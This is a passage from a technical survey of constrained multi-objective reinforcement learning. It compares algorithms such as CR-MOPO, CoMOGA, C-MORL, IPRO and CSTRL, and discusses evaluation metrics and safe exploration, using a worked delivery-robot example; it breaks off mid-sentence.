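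They prove convergence for problems with finitely many states and actions. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm draws its final policy at random from those that passed the check on costs. On average over that draw, the policy exceeds each limit by at most $\beta$, and its distance from Pareto optimality is at most $\beta/\psi_2$, where

$$\beta = O\!\left(\frac{m\,(1+\psi_2)\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}}{(1-\gamma)^2 \sqrt{T}}\right).$$

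Halving either bound takes four times as many rounds. A small $\psi_2$ also loosens the second bound, which is about 5.5 times larger at $\psi_2 = 0.1$ than at $\psi_2 = 1$.

Both guarantees are weaker than they may sound. The "distance" is the weighted shortfall from a safe Pareto-optimal policy, using the weights that make it smallest. Those weights always fall on one objective, so the distance is the smallest shortfall on any single objective. Route P at (3, 5) therefore has a distance of zero from the robot's (5, 5), although it makes two fewer deliveries. The constants are also large. With the constants in Gu and colleagues' preprint, the delivery robot would need about 40 million rounds before its excess risk was guaranteed to be at most 0.05, if it started with equal shares and $\psi_2$ were 1. This is a worst-case figure, and actual training may be far quicker.

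Gu and colleagues built a benchmark of six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One robot, a two-legged "half-cheetah", had to match a target speed and save energy while keeping its head near a set height. For the other five, the limit applied to the energy spent on actions, so it resembled a resource budget more than a protection against harm. On most tasks, the algorithm did not enforce the limits for the first 40 of 500 training epochs. The results show that CR-MOPO can bring a policy back within a limit, but they are weak evidence that it can prevent accidents.

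The comparison of CR-MOPO with LP3 used two tasks with a cost limit of 1.5. On the walking robot task, according to the journal version, CR-MOPO scored over 600 for movement and over 800 for height, against roughly 250 and 800 for LP3. The preprint swaps CR-MOPO's two figures, and by those numbers LP3 is ahead on height, so neither policy dominates the other. On the humanoid task, the journal version gives CR-MOPO about 600 for moving left and at least 400 for moving forward, against LP3's 400 and 300. The preprint again swaps CR-MOPO's figures, but in both versions CR-MOPO does at least about as well as LP3 on both objectives.

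Gu and colleagues also compared CR-MOPO with CRPO on the half-cheetah under a much tighter limit of 0.005, adding the objectives together for CRPO. CR-MOPO did better on both reward and cost. A variant that kept the limit but also treated the cost as an objective did better still. Gu and colleagues compare this variant to running down the middle of a road, where a small misstep does not force the runner to stop and climb back. Its results suggest that a limit can work together with the graded safety that Honari and colleagues favoured.

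### CoMOGA: requiring every objective to improve

Kim and colleagues' algorithm, CoMOGA, turns the objectives into constraints. It first works out how much each objective could gain from a step of length $\epsilon$ if it were the only one. For $H$ equal to the identity matrix, this is $e_i = \epsilon \|g_i\|$. It then requires each objective to gain at least the share $w_i$ of that amount, and looks for the shortest step that does so while keeping the predicted costs within their limits:

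$$\min_\Delta\; \Delta^\top H \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^\top \Delta \ge w_i e_i, \qquad V^c_j + b_j^\top \Delta \le \tau_j,$$

where $b_j$ is the gradient of cost $j$. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that existing software solves quickly. In three of Kim and colleagues' tasks it took about 0.01 seconds per update, or less than 0.2% of the training time. The calculations with $H$ took more, between 13% and 18%.

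If the resulting step is longer than $\epsilon$, CoMOGA shortens it to $\epsilon$ without changing its direction. If the current policy already breaks a limit, the algorithm leaves out the objectives and finds the shortest step that should bring the policy back within the limits. The delivery robot would begin with such a recovery step, because driving all four routes equally often gives a collision risk of 0.065.

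Take the two-parameter example with equal preferences and $\epsilon = 1$, and ignore costs for now. Alone, the first objective could gain 4 and the second 1, so the program requires gains of 2 and 0.5:

$$4\Delta_1 \ge 2, \qquad -0.8\Delta_1 + 0.6\Delta_2 \ge 0.5 .$$

The first condition gives $\Delta_1 \ge 0.5$, and the second then gives $\Delta_2 \ge 1.5$. The shortest solution is (0.5, 1.5), which has length 1.58, so CoMOGA shortens it to (0.32, 0.95). The first objective gains 1.26 and the second 0.32. Both gains are positive, but they fall short of the required amounts by the same proportion. Multiplying one of the rewards by ten would not change the step, because that objective's gain and requirement would both grow tenfold.

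Several methods for avoiding conflict come from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. MGDA (the multiple-gradient descent algorithm) maximises the smallest gain. PCGrad compares each gradient with the others and removes any part that points against them, using

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i^\top g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j \quad \text{if } g_i^\top g_j < 0,$$

and then adds up the results. In the table, every step has length 1.

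| Method | Step | Change in objective 1 | Change in objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | (0.98, 0.18) | +3.93 | −0.68 |
| MGDA | (0.12, 0.99) | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| PCGrad | (0.50, 0.87) | +1.98 | +0.12 |
| CoMOGA | (0.32, 0.95) | +1.26 | +0.32 |

Kim and colleagues note that neither MGDA nor PCGrad accounts for preferences. PCGrad favours the objective with the longer gradient, so its step here is the one CoMOGA would take if the first objective had a weight of 0.8. CAGrad, from which CR-MOPO's rule is derived, does allow preferences. It searches directions close to the weighted average of the gradients for the one that makes the smallest gain across the objectives as large as possible.

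If we add a cost with gradient (0, 1) that is 0.2 below its limit, the step must satisfy $\Delta_2 \le 0.2$, but the objectives require $\Delta_2$ to be at least 1.5. The program has no solution, so CoMOGA takes no step, even though the step (0.1, 0.2) would be safe. It would raise the first objective by 0.4 and the second by 0.04, and bring the cost exactly to its limit.

The failure arises because CoMOGA sets its requirements for a full-length step and only then shortens the step. The program would have a solution if $\epsilon$ were below about 0.13. In Kim and colleagues' convergence proof, $\epsilon$ shrinks over time, which eventually removes this obstacle, but their constrained experiments kept $\epsilon$ at 0.05. Gradient noise may free a stuck policy, but with exact gradients and a fixed $\epsilon$ it would stay stuck.

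### What CoMOGA reaches

Kim and colleagues prove that a slightly modified CoMOGA converges to a safe Pareto-optimal policy if states and actions are finite and some policy is strictly safe. The final policy maximises a weighted sum of the objectives within the limits, so in this setting, maximising that sum directly within the same limits would give an equally good policy. The updates determine the weights, which may differ from the owner's preference vector. The proof only rules out safe policies that are better on *every* objective, so the final policy may be only weakly Pareto-optimal if one of the weights settles at zero.

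If training avoids all conflict between objectives, the policy never gives up anything on any objective, so it can't move along the front. Suppose the delivery robot starts with Route P, at (3, 5), and every step is small and exact. It can then reach only the part of the safe front with at least 3 deliveries and at least 5 units of battery, which runs from (3, 7.5) through (4, 7) to (5, 5). It never reaches M or S, even if the owner cares about only one objective. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their trained policies may cover only a narrow part of the front, and suggest relaxing the ban on conflicts.

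In tests on simulated robots, CoMOGA trained one network that takes the preference vector as an input. Performance was measured by hypervolume, which grows as the learned front extends farther, and sparsity, which is low when policies are evenly spaced along the front. The baselines were LP3, CAGrad, and two methods based on weighted sums, PD-MORL and CAPQL. All except LP3 had Lagrange multipliers added to handle the limits.

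In the first set of tasks, a two-legged and a four-legged robot had to follow speed commands and save energy. The limits covered balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts. CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume and lowest sparsity on both robots and met every limit. Its lead was clearest on the two-legged robot, which falls more easily, while LP3 did about as well on the four-legged one.

In four Safety Gymnasium tasks, one or two robots had to drive to goals while avoiding hazards. A single robot's objectives were reaching goals and saving energy. With two robots, each robot's goals were a separate objective. CoMOGA stayed within the limits on all four tasks, with the highest hypervolume on each and the lowest sparsity on two. LP3 and PD-MORL each broke a limit on at least one task. CAPQL met every limit but performed poorly with a single robot.

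These results are averages over five random seeds. The graphs shade only a quarter of a standard deviation around each average, so the methods look more separated than they would if the shading covered a full standard deviation. The baselines also differ from CoMOGA in two ways at once. They combine the objectives differently, and they use multipliers to handle the limits.

Kim and colleagues changed one part of CoMOGA at a time on the legged robots. When they replaced the quadratic program's cost constraints with Lagrange multipliers, the costs became unstable. When they replaced the required improvements with a weighted sum of the objectives, the robots still met the limits reliably, but the hypervolume was lower. On these tasks, the cost constraints made training safe, and avoiding conflict between objectives improved the trade-offs.

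Results were more mixed on six tasks without limits. CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume on three of them, with large leads on a hopping robot and a humanoid. Every method except LP3 did well on a two-legged walker. Kim and colleagues suggest that the walker's rewards are designed well enough for all of these methods to find the best policies.

### Conflicts between reward and safety

Some newer methods apply the same geometry to a single reward and a measure of risk. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) takes the direction that raises the return and the direction that lowers risk, and projects each to remove the part that conflicts with the other. If the directions are (4, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), the projections are (1.44, 1.92) and (0, 0.6). A small enough step along any mixture that gives both projections positive weight raises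 the return and lowers the risk.

Hao and colleagues prove that when two objectives' gradients conflict, each update still improves both objectives. The proof assumes exact gradients and a fixed step size below a bound that does not depend on how sharply the gradients conflict. They contrast this with PCRPO, an earlier method that uses a similar projection but guarantees an improvement only in the sum of the two objectives.

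In the emergency-braking test, the policy stayed safe from every tested starting state and came within 1.05% of the best possible performance on average. The theory assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. The method also lowers risk whenever safety and performance conflict in an update, even where the owner would accept more risk for a better result. It is therefore better suited to rules a vehicle should never break than to rules that allow a limited amount of risk.

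*KFCPO* (2025) blends the reward and cost gradients, giving more weight to reward when the policy is well within the limit and more to cost as it nears the limit. This should avoid some of the abrupt switching in CRPO and CR-MOPO, which change the update direction completely when the policy breaks a limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) applies MGDA earlier, to the actions the agent tries while collecting data.

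### Is avoiding conflict worth the trouble?

Improving one objective at the expense of another can be correct. If the robot is at (4, 7) and its owner cares mainly about deliveries, it should move towards M and give up battery charge. Kim and colleagues are instead concerned that a neural network trained with a weighted sum can get stuck in a poor policy before it reaches a Pareto-optimal one. In their two-parameter example, one objective's gradient is much longer than the other's at one of the starting points, so following the weighted sum leads to a poor local optimum.

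In that case, part of the trouble comes from the lengths of the gradients, and rescaling them is a simpler remedy. When the gradients (4, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) are rescaled to length 1, their sum is (0.2, 0.6), which improves both objectives. The sum of two gradients of equal length never lowers either objective to first order. This is not guaranteed with three or more objectives, or with unequal weights, but a fair test of conflict avoidance should still compare it with a weighted sum of well-scaled rewards.

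According to *AutoScale* (2025), many large-scale studies of multi-task learning have found that weighted sums match or outperform specialised ways of combining gradients, although finding good weights can take many training runs. Gu and colleagues concede that weighted sums can be competitive, but argue that they may fall short under safety constraints.

By contrast, *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) reports that its method, ConicGrad, beat the plain weighted sum, PCGrad and CAGrad when training one network on ten robot-arm tasks. The network reached a success rate of 0.89, almost the same as the 0.90 from ten separately trained networks. However, the tasks were separate problems, each with its own reward, whereas a robot with several objectives has to balance them in every action.

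*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) studies that case. Robot rewards are often sums of many terms, some for the task and some for smooth or efficient movement. The paper's method, GCR-PPO, estimates a gradient for each term and applies PCGrad's projection with priorities, so a smoothness term can't weaken a task term. Lower-priority terms may still get worse. If $g_1$ has priority in the two-parameter example, the combined step is (4, 0.6), which lowers the second objective.

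GCR-PPO did better than the plain sum on 10 of 13 standard tasks, by 4.6% on average. Four of the gains were statistically significant, as was one loss, on a four-legged robot. The gains tended to be larger on tasks with more conflict. The average gain was about 80% on a set of humanoid running tasks with extra style objectives, but 2.6% on similar throwing tasks.

Treating all terms equally worked just as well on the standard tasks, with an average gain of 4.8%, but on the throwing tasks it performed 65% worse than the plain sum. On those tasks, the robots mostly solved the main task but missed the added objectives. The projection made training up to 54% slower. Munn and colleagues do not claim that the resulting policies are Pareto-optimal.

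Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, agree that objectives often conflict but reject the proposed solution. They found that the gradients of different objectives opposed each other in 36% to 53% of training steps, and that adding up the objectives too early cancelled 60% to 65% of the learning signal. Their method, D³PO, keeps the weighted sum but applies the weights later.

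D³PO builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that clips the learning signal once an action's probability has changed by more than a set proportion. D³PO rescales and clips each objective's signal separately before combining the signals. It also rewards the network for behaving differently under different preferences. On tasks with up to nine objectives, it produced broader and better fronts than earlier methods, including one that trained 200 networks.

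Ambadkar and colleagues argue that manipulating gradients breaks PPO's restriction on how far the policy may move in one update. GCR-PPO also builds on PPO, which suggests that this is not fatal in practice. Munn and colleagues also clipped each term separately and adjusted the learning rate to keep the policy's changes near a target size. On the standard tasks, learning a separate value estimate for each term gave a 2.1% gain without any projection, a little under half of the full method's gain. On the running and throwing tasks, that change alone made performance about 12% worse, so the projection and priorities were essential there.

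None of these three experiments included a safety limit. The most direct evidence for the constrained problem is still Kim and colleagues' comparison on two legged robots, where the weighted sum gave a smaller front but kept to the limits just as dependably. An engineer concerned mainly with safety could therefore start with well-scaled rewards and a weighted sum, then add conflict avoidance if the trade-offs are poor.

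## How is a whole range of trade-offs learned and measured?

An owner may not know which trade-off to choose before seeing what is possible, and may want a different one later. Researchers therefore often try to learn many policies spread along the Pareto front, as CoMOGA did with a single network.

### Separate runs, populations and single networks

The simplest method trains one policy for each preference vector. Steps of 0.1 give 11 vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 43,758 for nine, so training soon requires too much computation. Many of the runs may be redundant. With weighted sums and exact training, the delivery robot's 11 vectors yield only three policies: S, (4, 7) and M.

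Evolutionary methods keep a population of policies and repeatedly train the most promising ones. PG-MORL (Xu and colleagues, 2020) predicts how much each policy would improve under different preference vectors and trains the combinations with the largest predicted gains. *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that PG-MORL's results depend on the accuracy of these predictions. Choosing the combinations also becomes slow when there are many objectives.

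One network can instead take the preference vector as an extra input. Training usually draws a new vector for each run and uses its weights to combine the objectives' learning signals. The owner can then change the behaviour without retraining. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) changed the weights halfway through a game of Tetris, from favouring fast drops and combos to favouring rotations. After a short delay, the agent rotated pieces much more often.

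Liu and colleagues object that the gradients for different preferences can interfere in a shared network, which may then produce dominated policies for preferences it was not trained on. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), however, a single language model that received the preferences in its prompt reached a front comparable to that of separately trained models.

Another difficulty is that the best policy under a weighted sum can jump as the weights change, while a network's output usually changes gradually with its input. For the robot, the best policy jumps from (4, 7) to M at a delivery weight of 2/3. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, replace the weighted sum with the smooth Tchebycheff score. They prove that the best values then change at most in proportion to the change in the preference vector,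 provided that every weight stays above some positive minimum. Their proof covers problems without limits, but it should extend to limits on expected cost because it relies on the value set being a convex polytope. A variant of Li and colleagues' algorithm explores safely once and then plans for any preference.

### C-MORL: filling gaps in the front

Liu and colleagues' method, C-MORL, builds a set of policies in two stages. In the first stage, it trains a few policies in parallel, each for a fixed preference vector, and saves intermediate policies from these runs. For two objectives, it uses six vectors, with weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

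The second stage fills the gaps between them. C-MORL discards dominated policies and selects those whose neighbours on the front are farthest away, along with the best policy for each objective. From each selected policy, it tries to raise one objective at a time without losing much on the others. If $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $l$ the objective to raise, the next policy solves

$$\max_\pi V_l(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i(\pi) \ge \beta V_i(\pi_k) \;\text{ for every } i \ne l.$$

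Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.9, so each step may cost up to 10% of the return on every other objective. They enforce these thresholds with a logarithmic barrier, which means maximising

$$V_l(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \ne l} \log\bigl(V_i(\pi) - \beta V_i(\pi_k)\bigr).$$

The logarithm falls without bound as an objective approaches its threshold. With $m$ objectives, the barrier lowers the best achievable return by at most $(m-1)/t$ in theory, and $t$ was 20 in the experiments. The threshold rule assumes positive returns. If an objective had a return of −10, its threshold would be −9, which the current policy fails to meet.

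C-MORL uses these constraints to cover the front, not as safety limits. Suppose it starts from Route S at (2, 8) and raises deliveries. The first step is allowed to lower the battery saving to 7.2, so the policy moves to (3.6, 7.2) by using F on 20% of days. The second is allowed to lower it to 6.48, so the policy moves to (5.04, 6.48) by using F on 38% of days. The collision risk is then 0.076, above the owner's limit of 0.05, and C-MORL has no rule to prevent this. The risk limit could be added as another constraint, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

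When the owner states a preference, C-MORL picks the stored policy with the highest weighted sum. A weighted sum can't single out a point in the middle of an edge, such as (3.6, 7.2), so this step leaves some of the second stage's policies unused. An owner who wants that policy has to select it directly or use another scoring rule.

Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL on ten tasks, including simulated robots and the heating of a building with 23 zones. The table gives the hypervolumes of C-MORL and the best competing method, along with C-MORL's lead. The hypervolume's scale differs from task to task. The last column compares expected utility, the average weighted score over many preferences.

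| Task | Objectives | C-MORL | Best rival | Hypervolume lead | Expected utility lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecart | 3 | 6.77 | 6.05 | 12% | −7% |
| Lunar lander | 4 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 6% | 30% |
| Fruit tree | 6 | 3.67 | 3.66 | 0.3% | 6% |
| Hopper | 2 | 1.39 | 1.26 | 10% | 9% |
| Hopper | 3 | 2.29 | 1.94 | 18% | 7% |
| Ant | 2 | 3.13 | 3.10 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Ant | 3 | 4.09 | 3.82 | 7% | 7% |
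| Humanoid | 2 | 3.43 | 3.30 | 4% | 0.6% |
| Building | 3 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 15% | 6% |
| Building | 9 | 7.93 | 7.28 | 9% | 1% |

C-MORL had the largest hypervolume on every task and the highest expected utility on all but one. The paper's introduction mentions hypervolume gains of up to 35%, but the largest hypervolume lead over the next-best method is 18%. C-MORL's running time grows only linearly with the number of objectives. On the nine-objective building task, PG-MORL and two other methods exceeded the 100-hour limit.

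It is less clear which parts of C-MORL matter. On the three-objective ant task, choosing policies next to gaps gave a hypervolume of 4.10, compared with 3.91 for choosing at random, but each method had only three runs and the random choice had a standard deviation of 0.31. Changing $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.5 made almost no difference on the two-objective ant task.

A later comparison was also less favourable to C-MORL. Kubo and colleagues ranked six methods on each of eight tasks with discrete actions. C-MORL produced the most evenly spaced policies, but its average hypervolume rank was 4.12, hardly better than the 4.25 of a network trained with plain weighted sums. Kubo and colleagues' own method had the best average rank, 1.75. On expected utility, all six average ranks lay between 3.12 and 3.88, so the choice of method mattered much less.

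### Divide and conquer

C-MORL does not measure how much of the front is still missing. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, address this with IPRO, which searches objective space one region at a time. It starts with the best policy for each objective and a box that must contain the whole front. It then picks a point in the box and looks for a Pareto-optimal policy that beats this point on every objective. If it finds one, it can discard every value vector that the new policy dominates or that would beat the new policy on all objectives. If no such policy exists, it can rule out every value vector above the chosen point.

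Among the robot's three safe routes, without mixing, M (6, 3) is best for the first objective and S (2, 8) is best for the second, so the box runs from (2, 3) to (6, 8).

1. IPRO looks for a route that beats (2, 3) on both objectives and finds P at (3, 5). Two rectangles remain, from (3, 3) to (6, 5) and from (2, 5) to (3, 8).
2. It looks for a route that beats (3, 3) on both objectives. There is none, so it discards the larger rectangle.
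3. It looks for a route that beats (2, 5) on both objectives. Again there is none, and the search is complete.

IPRO has found Route P, which no weighted sum selects. Throughout the search, it also gives an upper bound on the distance from any undiscovered Pareto-optimal policy to the nearest known one, measured on the objective where they differ most. In this example, the bound starts at 4 and falls to 2, 1 and 0.

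Röpke and colleagues prove that IPRO brings this distance below any chosen tolerance in finitely many rounds. If each objective's range is $N$ times the tolerance, IPRO needs at most $N^m - (N-1)^m$ rounds for $m$ objectives. For $N = 10$, this bound is 19 rounds for two objectives but about 613 million for nine.

The guarantee assumes that each search finds a suitable policy whenever one exists. Linear programming can do this for randomised policies in a small, fully known problem. For deterministic policies with memory, the search is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and neural networks may fail to find a policy that exists. When a search misses an existing policy, IPRO corrects the record only if it later finds a policy that contradicts the failed search. Otherwise, part of the front stays missing. The theorem applies to any class of policies, so it would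 cover safe policies too if every search respected the limits, but Röpke and colleagues did not test that case.

One experiment compared three versions of IPRO with other methods on three tasks. One measure was the largest distance to any missing policy, so lower scores are better. The pooled results of all methods served as an estimate of the true front. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades treasure against fuel, and weighted sums miss part of the front. Two versions of IPRO found the whole front in every run, while the two methods based on weighted sums scored 5.2 and 28.6 on average. Those two methods did best on Minecart, which has a convex front, scoring 0.42 against 0.54 for the best version of IPRO. On a robot-arm task with four objectives, the best version of IPRO scored 2.84 and the best other method 8.5, but another version of IPRO scored 15. IPRO often needed more training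 data because it learns one policy at a time.

### Changing preferences during a run

Changing the preference during a run can break a safety limit even if the policy for every fixed preference is safe. Suppose the delivery robot may have at most 0.35 expected collisions a week. One policy drives F on Monday, another drives F on Tuesday, and both drive S the rest of the week. Each has 0.20 expected collisions a week. If the owner switches from the first policy to the second on Monday night, the robot drives F on both days and has 0.40 expected collisions that week, which is over the limit.

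Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, give a similar example with two steps. They also show that a ban on particular actions still holds when policies are switched, as does a limit on total cost if the policy changes only between runs. If the limit applies to the average cost over starting states, the choice of policy must not depend on where a run starts, because the owner could otherwise happen to pick each policy where it is most dangerous. If every run must stay within a budget, one remedy is to include the remaining budget in the state, as Sauté does, and train every policy to stay within it.

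Switching policies can also take the agent into unfamiliar states. Al Ozaibi, Toquebiau and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Feasible Scalarizations in Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using a Stochastic Meta-Policy*, note that a limit on average cost does little to constrain a policy's behavior in states it rarely visits. For example, a fast policy might bring a robot near an obstacle at a speed that the cautious policy never learned to handle.

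Their solution is to train the switching itself. Every five steps, a "meta-policy" looks at the current state and chooses weights for reaching goals, making progress, saving energy and avoiding collisions. A lower-level policy then acts on those weights. Training has three stages:

- The lower-level policy practises with random weights.
- Both policies train together without a limit.
- The lower-level policy stays fixed while the meta-policy learns to meet the collision limit, using Stooke and colleagues' PID method. An entropy bonus encourages it to keep a wide range of weights in use.

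In the test, a simulated point robot crossed a corridor with slowly moving obstacles in the middle. The limit was two collisions per 1,000-step episode. Collisions often exceeded the limit during the first two stages. They fell below it in the third, but the robot reached fewer goals. Near obstacles, the meta-policy put more weight on avoiding collisions and varied its weights less.

These results are preliminary because they come from three runs in one environment, without comparison to a competing method, and a smoothed average of collisions can hide bad episodes. Al Ozaibi and colleagues also found that the meta-policy sometimes acted as a corrective controller instead of choosing a stable trade-off. Since the meta-policy chooses the weights, the experiment doesn't test what happens when an owner changes them.

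In *BECON*, Bui and Huynh (2026) consider preferences and cost limits that drift during a run and may reach the agent late or with errors. They limit the expected cost at each step instead of the total, so two policies can't both use the same budget. Their agent estimates the current preference and limit from recent experience and blends these estimates with the stated values, relying more on the latter when its estimates are uncertain. They report better performance and constraint satisfaction than earlier methods under drift. However, the blending formula allows the agent to use a looser limit than the stated one, so an owner with a firm limit would need to rule that out.

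### Hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility

Researchers use several measures to compare learned fronts. The most common is hypervolume, the size of the region that at least one policy covers:

$$\mathrm{HV} = \mathrm{Vol}\Bigl(\bigcup_{v} [z, v]\Bigr),$$

where $v$ runs over the value vectors of the learned policies and $[z, v]$ is the box between a reference point $z$ and $v$. For the robot's three safe routes and a reference point of (0, 0), the height of the region is 8 up to two deliveries, 5 from two to three, and 3 from three to six. The area is

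$$2 \times 8 + 1 \times 5 + 3 \times 3 = 30.$$

*PA2D-MORL* (2026) notes that a set that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume. When neither set dominates, the choice of reference point can determine which hypervolume is larger. With the reference point at (0, 0), a learner that found M and P scores 24, and one that found P and S scores 21. With it at (−2, 0), they score 34 and 37, reversing the order.

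The size of a hypervolume is also hard to interpret. Measuring battery charge in units half as large doubles the robot's hypervolume to 60, though no policy has changed. With many objectives, small gains on each one multiply together. A lead of about 1% on each objective would produce C-MORL's 9% lead in hypervolume on the nine-objective building task, and its lead in expected utility was also about 1%.

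Sparsity measures the gaps between policies, and lower is better. Liu and colleagues sort the values of each objective, add up the squared gaps and divide by the number of policies minus one. The robot's deliveries are 2, 3 and 6, and its battery savings are 3, 5 and 8, so the sparsity is $(1 + 9 + 4 + 9)/2 = 11.5$. Ambadkar and colleagues instead use the average distance between neighbouring policies, which is about 3.4 here, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. Changing the units of one objective can also change which front has the lower sparsity.

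A poor front can have excellent sparsity. A learner that found only S and a near copy at (2.2, 7.9) would have a sparsity of 0.05. *LEMUR* (2026) therefore recommends reading sparsity together with hypervolume.

Expected utility needs no reference point, but it has two common definitions:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[\max_v w^\top v\bigr] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[w^\top v_w\bigr].$$

The first definition assumes the owner always gets the best learned policy for the preference vector $w$. The second uses $v_w$, the values of the policy the agent actually follows for $w$. Suppose the robot has learned M, P and S, and all delivery weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The first definition gives 5.89, with or without P, because P never has the highest weighted sum. If the robot mistakenly drove M whenever S was best and vice versa, the first definition would still give 5.89, but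 the second would give 3.61.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues show that this problem occurs in practice. They compared a network that takes preferences as input with an ordinary agent that ignores them. The ordinary agent had the larger hypervolume in two of three games, including a team battle game, where it scored 1.33 against 0.37. They suggest also measuring the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and its return. In Tetris, the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87, so the preferences worked as intended. In Snake, one was −0.66, meaning a higher weight tended to lower that objective's return. Policies can be poor even when the correlation is high, so it can only complement the other measures.

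Safety limits add two more ways for evaluation results to mislead. If a researcher includes the forbidden Route F, the robot's hypervolume rises from 30 to 49, so the learner scores higher for breaking the limit. Averaging costs over preferences can also hide violations. Suppose the robot drives F for a quarter of all preferences and S for the rest. Its average collision risk is 0.05, but owners whose preferences lead it to drive F face a risk of 0.20. A fair report would therefore exclude unsafe policies before computing hypervolume and give the highest cost for any preference.

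### Test suites

Most of these methods use MO-Gymnasium, a free collection of more than 20 tasks with several rewards. It includes Deep Sea Treasure, Minecart and simulated robots that have to balance, for example, speed against energy use. Its tasks have no separate safety limits. Safety Gymnasium gives its simulated robots a separate cost for hazards, but normally only one reward.

Researchers who need tasks with both multiple objectives and safety limits have to adapt existing ones. Kim and colleagues and Gu and colleagues each did this, but their tasks and limits differ, so their results are not directly comparable. *BEAVER* (2025) provides building-control tasks with hypervolume, expected utility and sparsity built in, and *GraphAllocBench* (2026) is a newer suite for networks that take preferences as input. De las Heras Molins and colleagues released PufferMO, a faster framework, because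 slow software has kept many experiments small and short.

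## Can the agent keep to the limits while it is still learning?

Most of the methods so far aim for a safe final policy, but the policies an agent tries along the way may break the limits. CoMOGA, for example, takes its recovery step only after a policy has exceeded a limit. Breaking a limit is harmless in a simulator, but a robot that learns on real roads has to drive a route to find out how dangerous it is. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines safe exploration more strictly, requiring every intermediate policy to be safe as well as the final one.

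### Total violation and zero violation

A weaker demand is to bound the total violation over $K$ training runs. There are two ways to add it up:

$$\Bigl[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(V^c(\pi_k) - \tau\bigr)\Bigr]^+ \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl[V^c(\pi_k) - \tau\bigr]^+,$$

where $[x]^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The sum on the left lets safe runs cancel unsafe ones. In the delivery robot's earlier cycle of one day on F and three on S, the unused allowance on S offsets F's excess risk, so the left-hand total returns to zero every four days. The right-hand total grows by 0.15 in the same period.

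*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the right-hand total grows more slowly than the number of runs. The share of runs that exceed a limit by any fixed amount therefore falls to zero. For example, if the total is 100 after 10,000 runs, at most 1,000 of them can have exceeded the limit by 0.1 or more. The paper does not guarantee safety in every run. It attributes this to the problem rather than the algorithm, because an agent that knows nothing about the costs can't be sure that even its first policy is safe.

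Zero violation therefore requires some prior knowledge. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that one known strictly safe policy is enough when there is a single reward. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, repeats the known policy until it has enough data to identify other safe policies. It then considers only policies whose cost is within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate, and runs the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. With high probability, no policy it runs breaks the limit. Most earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees on reward let the total violation over $K$ episodes grow in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$.

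### CSTRL step by step

Li and colleagues extend zero violation to several objectives. Their algorithm, CSTRL (constrained smooth Tchebycheff reinforcement learning), takes a preference vector $w$ and looks for the safe policy that scores best under the smooth Tchebycheff rule, which can reach the whole safe front. The owner must supply a strictly safe policy $\pi^0$ and its expected costs $c^0_j$. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest using a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits as $\pi^0$.

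Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from its past runs, each with a margin of error. The margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ tries of an action in a state.
2. It adds the margin to each estimated reward, which makes little-tried actions attractive. It then combines these optimistic rewards $\bar r_i$ into $\bar R = \sum_i y_i w_i \bar r_i$, where $y$ gives more weight to objectives with larger weighted shortfalls.
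3. It multiplies each entry of its current occupancy measure by $\exp(\eta \bar R)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. This shifts the policy towards promising actions.
4. The new table may break a limit or match no possible policy. The agent replaces it with the closest table that fits some plausible set of transition probabilities and meets the limits if costs are as *low* as the data allow. This table defines a candidate policy $\tilde\pi$.
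5. It computes $U_j$, the *highest* expected cost $j$ that the data allow for the candidate.
6. At the start of the next run, it picks $\pi^0$ with probability $\psi$ and the candidate otherwise, and follows that policy for the whole run.

The probability of falling back on the known policy is

$$\psi = \max_j \frac{[U_j - \tau_j]^+}{U_j - c^0_j}$$

if some $U_j$ exceeds its limit, and zero if none does. If no table passes step 4, the agent runs $\pi^0$.

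The two cost estimates have different purposes. The low one keeps a policy under consideration as long as it might be safe, and the high one limits how often the agent may try it. Suppose the delivery robot has estimated F's collision risk at 0.20, give or take 0.10, and already knows that S has no risk. Step 4 treats F's risk as 0.10, so the candidate may drive F half the time. Step 5 treats it as 0.30, which gives $U = 0.15$ and

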